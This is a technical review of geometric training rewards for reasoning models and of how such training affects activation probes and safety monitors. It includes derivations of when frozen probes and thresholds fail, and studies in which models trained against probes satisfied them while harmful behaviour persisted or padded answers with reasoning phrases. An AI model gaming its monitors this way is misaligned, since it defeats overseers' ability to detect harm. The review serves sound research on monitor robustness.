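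The paper also compares the effective rank of the first 500 tokens with that of the last 500 in responses to AIME 2025 problems. Among short responses, effective rank fell by 5% in correct ones and 20% in wrong ones. Among long responses, it fell by 13% and 27%. Wrong responses therefore had larger drops than correct ones of roughly similar length. Harder problems could cause both the wrong answers and the larger drops, and comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem would help to test this.

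Wang and colleagues argue that a transformer cannot easily recover lost dimensions by itself, because attention averages existing vectors and the nonlinearities in the MLPs only bend the set of hidden states. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, is still two-dimensional. This argument holds for intrinsic dimension but not for effective rank, which bending can increase because a crumpled sheet varies in three directions.

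The MRPO ablation lacks the most important control, a run that starts from 10,000 correct solutions the model found by ordinary sampling. Training on any large set of correct solutions to hard problems might bring a similar gain.

### ReLaX: gradients through the hidden states

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ReLaX*, put their geometric term into the loss, so its gradient changes the hidden states directly. Their measure, Dynamic Spectral Dispersion or DSD, concerns how hidden states change from one token to the next:

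1. A small network turns each last-layer hidden state $x_t$ into 50 features $g(x_t)$, each between 0 and 1. It trains only at the first step and then stays frozen.
2. For each response, a least-squares fit finds the matrix $K$ for which $Kg(x_t)$ best predicts $g(x_{t+1})$.
3. DSD is the variance of the magnitudes $|\lambda_i|$ of the eigenvalues of $K$.

Each eigenvalue's magnitude describes how long a pattern in the features lasts. At a magnitude of 0.9, 35% of the pattern is left after ten tokens, while at 0.1, only 1% is left after two. DSD is high when some patterns last and others vanish immediately, and zero when all of them fade at the same rate.

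DSD measures a different property from effective rank. Two uncorrelated features with equal variance have an effective rank of 2, however they change from token to token. If both jump randomly at every token, both eigenvalues are near 0 and so is DSD. If one drifts slowly instead, the eigenvalue magnitudes are about 1 and 0, and DSD is about 0.25. Shuffling a response's tokens would change DSD but not effective rank.

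If no pattern grows, all magnitudes lie between 0 and 1, and DSD cannot exceed 0.25. Yet ReLaX starts to restrain a response only when its DSD passes 10. A variance of 10 requires at least one magnitude above 6, so at least one pattern must grow more than sixfold with every token. Features between 0 and 1 cannot grow this fast for more than a few tokens. Unless the code rescales DSD, values this high probably reflect an unstable fit rather than flexible reasoning.

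The term that raises DSD, in a group of $R$ responses, is

$$L=\ln\frac1R\sum_{i=1}^R e^{-a_iD_i},\qquad a_i=\max(\hat A_i,0),$$

where $D_i$ is the DSD of response $i$. Training minimizes $L$ with a weight of 0.1. (The printed objective adds $L$ to a quantity that training maximizes, which would lower DSD.) Responses with a DSD above 10 also receive a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

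The factor $a_i$ limits the pressure to responses that did better than their group's average. Removing it led to a collapse below the accuracy of the untrained model. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model then explored in useless directions too. The formula suggests a second reason. The pressure on response $i$ is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial D_i}=\frac{a_ie^{-a_iD_i}}{\sum_je^{-a_jD_j}} .$$

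Without the factor, every $a_i$ is 1 and the pressures in a group always add up to 1, however high DSD is. With the factor, responses below the average contribute a constant to the denominator, so the total pressure falls as DSD rises. If half the responses have an advantage of +1 and the rest −1, the total pressure is 0.5 when every DSD is 0 and 0.007 when every DSD is 5. The pressure is zero when all responses are right or all are wrong, because every advantage is zero. MRPO's bonus, by contrast, is most influential when all responses are right.

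Although this pressure fades, DSD grew without limit and training collapsed after about 50 steps when Zhang and colleagues removed the threshold of 10 on a 3-billion-parameter model. Thresholds of 10, 25 and 50 worked about equally well, but the weight of the term mattered more. On a vision-language model of the same size, a weight of 0.1 gave the highest reward, 0.3 did only marginally better than plain GRPO, and 1.0 did worse. The entropy of the model's predictions kept rising with the weight, so more varied predictions did not necessarily mean better answers.

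With these settings, ReLaX improved the average over six sets of mathematics problems for every model tested:

| Starting model | GRPO | ReLaX |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.4% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.6% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.9% | 57.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.1% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 44.1% | 52.4% |

The averages for the three Qwen2.5 models differ from the published averages, which divide the sum of six scores by seven. The gains are much larger than MRPO's. For the two 7B models, however, the GRPO column shows scores for models published by another project, so differences in training may explain part of the gain. Two sets of AMC problems account for more than three quarters of the gain for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B.

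Zhang and colleagues found no strong correlation between a response's DSD and its correctness. On the vision-language model, a bonus for token entropy raised DSD but lowered performance. On the same model, KL-Cov, which limits updates on the tokens most responsible for falling entropy, beat plain GRPO even though DSD still declined. ReLaX may therefore help by slowing the loss of variety in the model's outputs, and acting on DSD is one of several possible ways to do this.

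### Rewards for similar responses

Latent-GRPO, from Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Silence the Judge*, rewards similarity between responses and uses no correct answers. It takes the last token's hidden state from each of eight responses to a problem and scales it to unit length, which gives $\tilde h_i$. It then estimates a centre $\mu$ by repeating two steps five times:

$$w_i\propto e^{-d_i^2/2\sigma^2},\qquad \mu\leftarrow\frac{\sum_iw_i\tilde h_i}{\lVert\sum_iw_i\tilde h_i\rVert},$$

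where $d_i=\lVert\tilde h_i-\mu\rVert$ and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the distances. Outliers thus lose influence on the centre. The reward rises from 0 for the most distant response to 1 for the nearest:

$$R_i=\frac{d_{\max}-d_i}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}} .$$

The evidence for this reward comes from problems like one in GSM8K, for which the model wrote 1,000 responses. The 913 correct responses were on average 0.249 from the centre, and the 34 wrong ones were on average 1.029 from it. But when 91% of responses are correct, the centre will lie near them regardless of how the hidden states represent correctness. If most responses shared the same wrong answer, the centre would probably move towards those responses instead. Latent-GRPO is in effect a soft majority vote, and the sharpening argument of He and colleagues applies to it.

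Because of the scaling, one response gets 0 and another gets 1 even if all eight are correct and almost identical. A model could raise its similarity by ending every response with the same stock phrase, but the normalization would cancel any gain that all responses shared.

Latent-GRPO beat a reward based on the correct answers in every comparison, for example by 82.3% to 79.9% on GSM8K with Qwen3-4B. But that baseline looks faulty on MATH, where it reached only 42.1% with Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 65.8% when GPT-4o judged the answers. The cause could be a checker that rejects correct answers in an unexpected format.

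On five benchmarks outside the training data, the average score rose from 78.5% to 81.9% for the 4B model and from 59.1% to 61.6% for the 1.7B model. It fell from 39.5% to 37.2% for the 0.6B model, which lost 10 points on MATH-500. Using GPT-4o's judgements as the reward lowered the smallest model's performance slightly more, so the decline may not be specific to the geometric reward.

*Right Makes Might* avoids the majority problem by comparing only correct responses. Its loss term, Hidden-Align, pulls these responses' last-layer hidden states together at the token just before the answer marker. These states already had a cosine similarity of about 0.84 before this training. Compared with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a looser upper clipping limit, Hidden-Align improved average pass@1 on eight mathematics benchmarks by 3.8, 6.2 and 5.4 points for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 14 billion parameters.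 Pass@$k$ also improved at all three sizes, so aligning the correct responses at this point did not make the models lose their rarer solutions.

The paper interprets the shared state as a "correct decision" representation, but part of the similarity may arise because the last layer at this position only has to predict the answer marker, which is the same for every problem. Measuring the cosine similarity between correct responses to different problems would show how much of the similarity is specific to the answer. Any benefit for the answer must come from earlier layers, which the gradient also changes and which later tokens can attend to.

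### Wide paths with a common end

A reward for spread and a reward for similarity can both be high because they act on different matrices. Let $e_1,\dots,e_6$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors. Suppose one response has hidden states $e_1,e_2,e_3,c$, in that order, and another has $e_4,e_5,e_6,c$. Once its mean is subtracted, each response matrix has three equal eigenvalues, so its effective rank is 3, the highest possible for four tokens. The two final states are identical, so their cosine similarity is 1.

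In a response of 1,000 tokens, the final state is one row in 1,000 and usually has a negligible effect on the covariance. In MRPO's shorter windows, it is still only one row in 64. Training could therefore satisfy MRPO's reward and the Hidden-Align loss at the same time. Conversely, responses could lie far apart with no spread within any of them, if each response stayed at its own single vector.

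Neither kind of reward determines the dataset matrix across problems. Hidden-Align could give each problem its own common end point, which would keep the differences between problems. It could also move the end points of different problems closer together, since no term in the alignment loss keeps them apart.

### What kept training stable

The methods differ in how they use correct answers and how they limit the geometric term:

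| Method | Where the score enters | Role of correct answers | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | advantage | a reward for correctness supplies the main advantage | acceleration adjusts the weights |
| MRPO | reward | only correct answers earn the bonus | the bonus is at most half the reward for correctness |
| ReLaX | loss | only responses above the group average count | weight of 0.1, drift penalty above a DSD of 10 |
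| Latent-GRPO | reward | none | rewards between 0 and 1, drift penalty of 0.1 |
| Hidden-Align | loss | only correct responses are compared | acts at a single token |

ReLaX provides the only direct evidence about which of these safeguards are necessary, because Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time. The restriction to rewarded responses and the threshold each prevented a collapse. These results apply most clearly to terms whose gradient flows through the hidden states. MRPO remained stable without a drift penalty over four passes through its 3,000 problems, perhaps because wrong answers received no reward. Latent-GRPO training also finished without any check on correctness, but its smallest model declined, so it is weak support for omitting the check.

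Several groups measured more than single-attempt accuracy. The results for VERL, MRPO and Hidden-Align include pass@$k$. Zhang and colleagues tracked entropy, response length and gradient size under ReLaX, and the Latent-GRPO tests included general knowledge. These measures all concern the model's outputs or the course of training.

The MRPO, ReLaX and Latent-GRPO papers include no safety tests and no comparisons of probes before and after training. Wang and colleagues warn that moving a model outside its usual subspace may let it bypass safety guardrails, but they did not test whether it still refuses harmful requests. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* for the VERL paper, Huang and colleagues answered "no" when asked whether they had discussed potential risks.

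## How a changed spectrum affects probes and monitors

The papers on geometric rewards contain little evidence about probes, so this section derives the likely effects. The formulas and worked numbers rest on idealized assumptions, usually that scores are normally distributed. The measurements that test them come from ordinary fine-tuning and model releases, not from training that rewarded geometry.

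### What retraining can undo

Suppose training replaces every hidden state $h$ with $h'=Ah+b$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. This moves the mean to $A\mu+b$ and can change the spectrum drastically, but a linear probe can compensate just as an output layer can. For a probe with score $w^\top h+c$, choose the new weights and offset

$$w'=A^{-\top}w,\qquad c'=c-w'^\top b .$$

Then $w'^\top h'+c'=w^\top h+c$ for every input. A linear probe can therefore produce exactly the same sets of scores after training as before, so an unregularized probe retrained on enough data performs as well as it did before.

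Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, use this invariance to argue for linear probes. They also prove a converse for the last layer. If two models give identical output scores on every input, their last-layer hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map, provided that the hidden states span the whole space and the output matrices have full rank. Two such models support the same linear probes at that layer, even if their spectra are very different. The theorem does not cover the middle layers, where many monitors operate.

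A frozen probe keeps $w$ and $c$. Its score on the new hidden state $Ah+b$ is $w^\top Ah+w^\top b+c$, so it behaves like a probe with direction $A^\top w$ on the old hidden states. Suppose there are two uncorrelated coordinates, only the first differs between the classes, and $A$ swaps them. A frozen probe on the first coordinate can then no longer separate the classes, but a retrained probe works as well as before. The swap leaves the covariance eigenvalues unchanged, so a frozen probe can fail even when the effective rank stays the same.

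Real changes are milder than a swap. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them to reasoning models distilled from them. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 30° to 35°. The separation $d'$ is the gap between the two classes' mean scores divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the classes are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, a frozen probe keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of its separation after a turn of angle $\theta$, which is 82–86% here. The probes kept 88–98%, probably because part of the rotation was perpendicular to their weights.

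### Penalties and small samples

The invariance holds if the training objective depends only on the probe's scores. Regularization usually adds a penalty on $\lVert w\rVert^2$, which also depends on the coordinates. If training shrinks a useful direction tenfold, the probe needs a weight ten times larger to produce the same scores, and the penalty on that weight grows a hundredfold. In ridge regression on uncorrelated features, a penalty of strength $\kappa$ keeps a fraction $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\kappa)$ of the unpenalized weight on a direction with variance $\lambda_i$. With $\kappa=0.1$, reducing the variance from 1 to 0.01 lowers this fraction from 91% to 9%, and the probe relies on other directions instead. Standardizing each coordinate first, as Tsatsos does, cancels rescaling of individual coordinates but not stretching along directions that mix them.

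Stopping training early has a similar effect. *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth et al., 2020) shows that when gradient descent trains a linear model with squared error, starting from zero, it has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda_it}$ of the final weight for a direction with variance $\lambda_i$ by time $t$. At $t=3$ this is 95% for a variance of 1 and 3% for a variance of 0.01. After whitening, it is 95% for both. With more examples than dimensions, whitening doesn't change the final solution's predictions, but it makes a probe stopped early fit the directions that had low variance as fast as those that had high variance. This helps if the low-variance directions carry the signal and hurts if they carry noise. A reward that flattened the spectrum of the dataset matrix would have the same effect on such a probe.

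With fewer examples than dimensions, the invariance guarantees very little. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, prove that a similarity measure with this invariance cannot distinguish between any two representations whose rank equals the number of examples. At that rank, many different linear probes can fit any labels perfectly, both before and after training. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, note that logistic regression with a vanishing penalty tends towards the probe with the largest margin. Stretching the hidden states changes which probe that is, because a margin is a distance. Having fewer examples than dimensions is common in practice. Tsatsos, for example, had 450 labelled prompts for hidden states with 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions.

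### Stretching compared with noise

A difference-of-means probe uses $\Delta=\mu_1-\mu_0$, the difference between the two classes' mean hidden states, as its weights. It needs little data, but it lacks the full invariance. After a linear change, its direction in terms of the old hidden states is $A^\top A\Delta$, which generally equals the old direction only if $A$ rotates the space or scales it uniformly. The Fisher discriminant, $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta$, corrects for the covariance $\Sigma_W$ within the classes and is fully invariant. Sadeghi and Becker connect the two through the family

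$$w_\kappa\propto(\Sigma_W+\kappa I)^{-1}\Delta ,$$

which approaches the difference of means for large $\kappa$ and the Fisher discriminant for small $\kappa$, as long as $\Sigma_W$ is invertible.

Training rarely applies an exact linear map. Write $h'=Ah+b+e$, where $e$ is new variation with covariance $\Sigma_e$, unrelated to the old hidden state and to the class. The best separation that any retrained linear probe can reach, for Gaussian classes, is then given by

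$$d'^2=(A\Delta)^\top\big(A\Sigma_WA^\top+\Sigma_e\big)^{-1}A\Delta .$$

If $e=0$ and $A$ is invertible, this equals the original $\Delta^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta$. The separation can fall only if training adds variation or removes directions.

Take two uncorrelated directions with variances of 1 and 0.01 within each class, and gaps between the class means of 2 and 0.2. Training could stretch the second direction tenfold, which raises its variance to 1 and its gap to 2. It could also add noise that raises the variance to 1 but leaves the gap at 0.2. The separations are:

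| Probe | Before | After stretching | After adding noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher discriminant, frozen | 2.83 | 2.19 | 0.40 |
| Fisher discriminant, retrained | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.01 |
| Difference of means, frozen | 2.02 | 2.19 | 2.01 |
| Difference of means, retrained | 2.02 | 2.83 | 2.01 |

Stretching does not harm the retrained Fisher probe, and it improves the difference-of-means probe. Adding noise destroys most of the second direction's contribution, and retraining cannot recover it. Yet both changes make the covariance within each class the identity. If target cases are rare, both also raise the effective rank of the whole dataset from about 1.06 to about 2, so a reward on effective rank would favour them equally.

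The noise affects the frozen Fisher probe most because the probe gives a large weight to a low-variance direction. This may help explain why difference-of-means probes matched or beat logistic regression in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), which transferred probes between models.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, found no such advantage. They fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data in 138 runs, and 84 of the resulting models refused clearly fewer harmful requests. In those 84 models, at the last token before the answer, frozen logistic probes kept a median of 38% of their separation, compared with 39% for frozen difference-of-means probes and 67% for retrained logistic probes. At the last token of the request, the frozen probes lost none of their separation.

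Cao and colleagues interpret the gap between 38% and 67% as a change of layout and the remaining third as a loss that retraining does not recover. The first inference is sound, but the second is less certain. They fitted the retrained probes on 864 requests, far fewer than the number of hidden-state dimensions, and used a penalty, so some of that third could come from rescaling. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, also found that retrained probes recover most of what frozen ones lose.

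### When the threshold stays fixed

A monitor also depends on its threshold. Suppose its scores are normal with a spread of 1, centred at 0 for ordinary inputs and at 3 for target cases. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms and detects 75% of target cases. In general, with a gap $g$, a spread $s$, ordinary inputs centred at 0 and $\Phi$ the normal distribution function,

$$\text{false alarms}=1-\Phi(2.33/s),\qquad \text{detection}=\Phi\big((g-2.33)/s\big).$$

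The last column of the table shows detection after the operators reset the threshold to 1% false alarms, which equals $\Phi(g/s-2.33)$:

| Change in the scores | Gap | Spread | False alarms | Detection | Detection after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 1% | 75% | 75% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 3 | 1 | 9% | 95% | 75% |
| All scores grow by half | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6% | 93% | 75% |
| Only the spread grows | 3 | 1.5 | 6% | 67% | 37% |
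| Gap and spread both shrink | 1 | 0.5 | under 0.001% | 0.4% | 37% |

In the second and third rows, the scores keep their order, so a new threshold fully restores performance. In the last two, the ratio of gap to spread has fallen from 3 to 2, so both monitors detect only 37% of target cases after the threshold is reset. Before the reset, one raises six times as many false alarms as intended, while the other raises almost no alarms and misses nearly every target case.

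AUROC, the usual measure of a probe's quality, would not reveal the monitor's failure to flag target cases. AUROC is the probability that a random target case scores higher than a random ordinary input. For normally distributed scores, this equals $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$. It falls only from 0.98 to 0.92 in the last two rows, and not at all in the two before them.

Frozen thresholds fail like this in practice. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds for 1% false alarms on harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later version. Across 18 combinations of update and prompt set, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, where detection also dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. The largest rise in false alarms, from 1.01% to 15.12%, occurred when the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B replaced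 the base model, even though AUROC changed by only 0.0058.

Shire and Kim also tested whether the mean and spread are enough to explain these changes. They shifted and stretched the old scores to match the new mean and standard deviation, then counted how many passed the threshold. The method uses scores from after the update, so it does not forecast the change. It reproduced the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases, while shifting alone did so in 73.0%. Among the 22 cases where the rate had clearly moved, the shares were 77% and 41%. The derivation above is therefore a fair approximation, but it is less accurate when the rate clearly moves.

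Resetting the threshold requires only harmless prompts. In the nine cases Shire and Kim report, it brought false alarms back to within 2% of the target rate. However, a reset can't restore lost separation between harmful and harmless prompts. For the Mistral update with the largest rise, detection was 35.1% after the reset, compared with 39.6% before the update. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that moving only the threshold improved many frozen probes but made some worse.

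### Distances and dictionaries

Some monitors have no examples of the target cases and instead flag hidden states that are far from ordinary ones. The Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation relative to the usual variance in its direction:

$$D^2=(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)=\sum_i\frac{a_i^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where $a_i$ is the deviation along principal direction $i$. If the detector keeps its old $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ while the hidden states' mean and covariance become $\mu'$ and $\Sigma'$, the expected squared distance of an ordinary input is

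$$\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma')+(\mu'-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu'-\mu).$$

With 51 directions and no change in the spectrum, the expected squared Mahalanobis distance is 51. Doubling the variance of 50 of those directions raises it to $1+2\times50=101$. If the hidden states are Gaussian, a threshold of about 77 gives 1% false alarms before the change, but roughly 89% of ordinary inputs exceed it afterwards. The same change can at most double the variance of a linear probe's score, which raises its false alarms from 1% to at most 5%. The Mahalanobis detector is affected more because it adds up the changes in all directions, however small their variance. Halving the 50 variances instead lowers the expected squared distance to 26, and the detector almost never raises an alarm.

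A reward on effective rank could favour this kind of change. Spectrum A, the earlier example, has one large eigenvalue and fifty small ones. Doubling each small eigenvalue raises the effective rank from 14.1 to 25.6 and the stable rank from 2 to 3.

Refitting $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ makes the Mahalanobis distance invariant to any invertible linear change, as with the Fisher discriminant. But refitting does not protect it from added noise directions, even if they leave all the old information intact. Each direction adds random variation to $D^2$, and the total standard deviation for $d$ directions is $\sqrt{2d}$. An anomaly that adds 30 to $D^2$ therefore raises it by 3.0 standard deviations with 51 directions, but by only 0.9 with 501. A linear probe trained on enough labels could give the 450 extra directions zero weight.

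Image models show a similar dilution. In an example from *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), the average distances of familiar and unfamiliar images were similar in all but the 120 directions with the most variance. However, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found a vision transformer for which the low-variance directions worked best, so no single spectrum is best for all Mahalanobis detectors. They also report that performance can shift sharply with fine-tuning.

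A sparse autoencoder approximates each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and each feature can serve as a detector. A typical feature is active when a projection of the hidden state exceeds a threshold. If the projection is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 2, the feature is active on 2.3% of inputs. If the standard deviation rises to 1.5 and the threshold stays the same, the feature is active on 9.1%.

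Unlike a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder remains sensitive to the scale of each direction even after retraining. It is trained to minimize squared reconstruction error, so stretching a direction changes which features are worth learning. This complicates a test in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which compares a frozen autoencoder with one fine-tuned on the changed model. If fine-tuning closes the performance gap, the frozen autoencoder was merely out of date. If the gap remains, the representation has changed, but an invertible stretch could be the cause, so the test does not establish that information was lost.

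### Which rewards could do which

VERL, MRPO and ReLaX score response matrices, so they need not change the differences between inputs that most monitors rely on. But more spread within a response does affect a monitor that flags a response if any token's score is too high. With 1,000 independent tokens and a threshold set for false alarms on 1% of responses, increasing the spread of the token scores by 10% raises that rate to about 5%. Tokens in real text are not independent, so the true figure would differ.

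If SR-GRPO scored the trained model's own hidden states instead of a frozen copy's, the reward could rise simply because the states' shared mean shrank. The smaller mean would shift all of a probe's scores by the same amount, which a new threshold would correct.

A reward on effective rank favours both stretching and noise. The correctness requirement in MRPO protects information the model needs for its answers, but a monitor may need other information, such as whether a request is harmful.

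Small directions can merge without a clear change in stable rank, as spectrum A showed, and no probe can then recover the differences between them. Stable rank also rises when the leading direction shrinks. Shrinking alone is reversible, but if the model stops representing whatever varied along that direction, a monitor that depended on it fails permanently. Removing the leading directions did not hurt performance on SciQ, but a monitor's target could still lie along them.

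A fall in rank does not necessarily make a representation worse. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) points out that removing irrelevant coordinates can preserve a representation's quality, even though the removal is irreversible. The effect on a monitor depends on whether the removed directions contained the property it is meant to detect.

Hidden-Align could most directly remove information that probes use, because its gradient pulls the hidden states of correct responses together. If one response solves a problem and another exploits a flaw in the checker, both count as correct. If their hidden states became identical at the aligned token, no probe on the last layer at that token could tell them apart, however much training data it had. Their hidden states might still differ at earlier layers or other tokens.

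## Experiments on probes after training on activations

No published study appears to have compared probes before and after training with a reward for rank or isotropy. The closest experiments rewarded or penalized a probe's score, then tested whether probes could still detect the property that the original probe measured, and retrained probes usually could. But most of these experiments put little direct pressure on the hidden states, and a reward for rank would act on many more directions than a single probe's score does.

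### Training against toxicity probes

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, reply to toxic online comments. Each of their probes was a logistic regression on layer-20 hidden states, averaged over the tokens of a reply. They trained each probe on 500 replies that a separate text classifier had labelled as toxic or harmless.

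They used the probes in two kinds of training:

- For preference training with DPO, the untrained model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. The reply with the lowest probe score became the preferred one, and the reply with the highest score became the rejected one. In a baseline run, the text classifier chose the pairs instead.
- For supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments, they added the probe's estimated probability of toxicity to the loss, $L=L_{\text{LM}}+\lambda\,p_{\text{probe}}(h)$, with $\lambda=1$. The probe stayed fixed, and the gradient passed through it into the hidden states.

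Wehner and Fritz ran both methods with one probe and with ten. With ten, DPO averaged the probes' scores, while supervised training used the probes in turn. Afterwards, they measured the AUROC of the probes used in training, two frozen probes not used in training, and two probes retrained on the new hidden states.

| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out frozen probes | Retrained probes |
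|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22–23% of the replies were toxic. DPO reduced this share. Supervised training on toxic text raised it, though by less when the probe penalty was added. Retrained probes scored at least 0.926 in every run that trained against probes. Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles add little when probes can be retrained. The supervised runs support this conclusion better than the DPO runs, where using ten probes also improved the retrained probes.

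The differences are small for an experiment with one random seed and 100 test prompts. The supervised runs differ by three replies, and the two DPO runs with probes differ by one. If the AUROCs come from the same 100 replies, the baseline DPO run had only 11 toxic replies, and its AUROC of 0.770 has a standard error of about 0.09. In that run the retrained probes also did worse than the frozen ones. They may have had too few toxic examples to learn from, since 500 new replies from this model would include only about 55. Lost information cannot explain the result, because with enough data a retrained probe could at least match a frozen one.

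Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with probes gives the model an incentive to keep the features the probes use. However, the DPO loss contains only token probabilities, and the probes scored the base model's replies before training began. Training could not change those scores, and the loss did not reward the model for preserving the features behind them. The probes only determined which text the model learned to prefer, much as the frozen scorer does in SR-GRPO.

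The supervised penalty acted only weakly on the hidden states. In a separate test with ten probes, Wehner and Fritz raised $\lambda$ from 1 to 1,000 and tried three ways of combining the scores. Toxicity stayed between 32% and 42%, and raising $\lambda$ did not consistently help. They report probe accuracy only for $\lambda=1$, so the high AUROCs do not show how accurate probes would be under a stronger penalty.

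The penalty also acts along one direction at a time. The weights of different probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.25. If training moves a hidden state along one probe's weights, the score of another probe with equally long weights changes by only a quarter as much on average. Held-out probes could therefore keep working because the training had much less effect on their scores.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained two chat models to be less harmful and Qwen3-14B to be more honest. The main term of the loss was the probe score, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. When the probe stayed frozen, the model learned to satisfy it while its harmful behaviour continued. Updating the probe after every training step reduced the harmful behaviour. In both the harmfulness and honesty settings, a newly trained probe then reached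 an AUROC comparable to that of a probe on the original model, so the property was still linearly decodable.

### Rewards from a frozen model's probes

At the interpretability company Goodfire, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to teach Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own false claims. Their method has three steps:

1. Two monitoring probes locate factual claims in a response and estimate whether each one is false.
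2. The model gets the suspicious claims back and decides whether to maintain, retract or correct them.
3. A further probe, one for retractions and another for corrections, estimates whether the model has dealt with the claim properly. The reward is this estimate multiplied by the base model's ratings of legibility and relevance.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search access, supplied the labels for the probes. During reinforcement learning, the reward probes used the frozen base model's hidden states, as SR-GRPO's reward does.

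The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model when it chose the best of 32 proposed corrections. Only 10 of the 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims. Another 13 came from resolving claims, and 35 came from inserting the corrections into the response, which reduced hallucinations in the text that followed. Hallucinations fell by roughly 31% when the untrained model used the same monitor and inserted corrections, so much of the improvement did not require training on the probes' scores.

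Prasad and colleagues then ran the reward probes on the trained model's own hidden states. Using the probes to choose among 32 corrections worked about as well as it did with the base model's hidden states. This suggests that the probes still ranked corrections usefully, but the comparison used only one seed and would not reveal a shift common to all the scores.

The monitoring probe, whose score was never part of the reward, also continued to work. With its threshold fixed at 0.7, 85% of the claims it flagged in the trained model's responses were false, and it caught 56% of all false claims. Without inserted corrections, the figures were 88% and 61%. The probe's AUROC before training was 0.94, but that does not measure how many claims it would have caught at the same threshold. In the later test, another probe also replaced Gemini in locating the claims. It is therefore unclear whether training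 made the monitor worse.

Several of the same researchers use probe scores to remove unwanted incentives in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, replace a reward $r$ with

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda s(x,y),$$

where $s$ measures how strongly a response expresses a concept. A probe, a steering vector or a sparse autoencoder feature can supply the score. To test the idea, they altered 5% of the training data so that Llama-3.1-8B would learn traits such as formality or overconfidence. Reward shaping during preference training substantially reduced the traits, by amounts that varied from one trait to another. This measures the model's behaviour, and a model could express a trait less often whether or not the original probe still detects it. The same subtraction could remove a known side effect of a rank reward, such as a preference for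 short responses.

### A correctness probe before and after optimization

A student project at Stanford shows that a probe can perform differently under ordinary reinforcement learning than when it is used as the reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. They fitted a linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning to predict whether its answer would be correct.

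After 100 steps of reinforcement learning with a program that checked the answers, the AUROC of a retrained probe rose from 0.904 to 0.980. A frozen probe from the supervised model reached 0.953 on the new model, higher than its 0.904 on the supervised model. The model's responses had also changed, and its right and wrong answers may simply have become easier to tell apart.

Yeung and Ramaswamy then made the probe's score the only reward. Over another 100 steps, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. In a second run, which started from the supervised model, accuracy fell from 30% to 17%. In that run, the model learned to fill its responses with phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "step by step". Before this training, the use of such phrases had a 0.32 correlation with correctness. Afterwards, every response contained several of them, and the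 correlation was 0.03.

The probe used a copy of the model that Yeung and Ramaswamy regularly updated to the latest checkpoint. Training used the probe's score as a plain number, with no gradient through the hidden states. The failure occurred despite the updates to the copy, though the probe's own weights stayed fixed. An average score of 0.99 makes the original threshold useless, but it doesn't show whether a retrained probe could have separated right answers from wrong ones.

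Multiplying the probe's score by the checker's reward avoided the collapse. A readable but wrong answer could then receive at most 0.1, compared with 1 for a correct one. This is similar to MRPO's rule that only correct answers receive the geometric bonus. Accuracy on the first answer was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% with the checker's reward alone, but the difference was not significant when each problem counted once.

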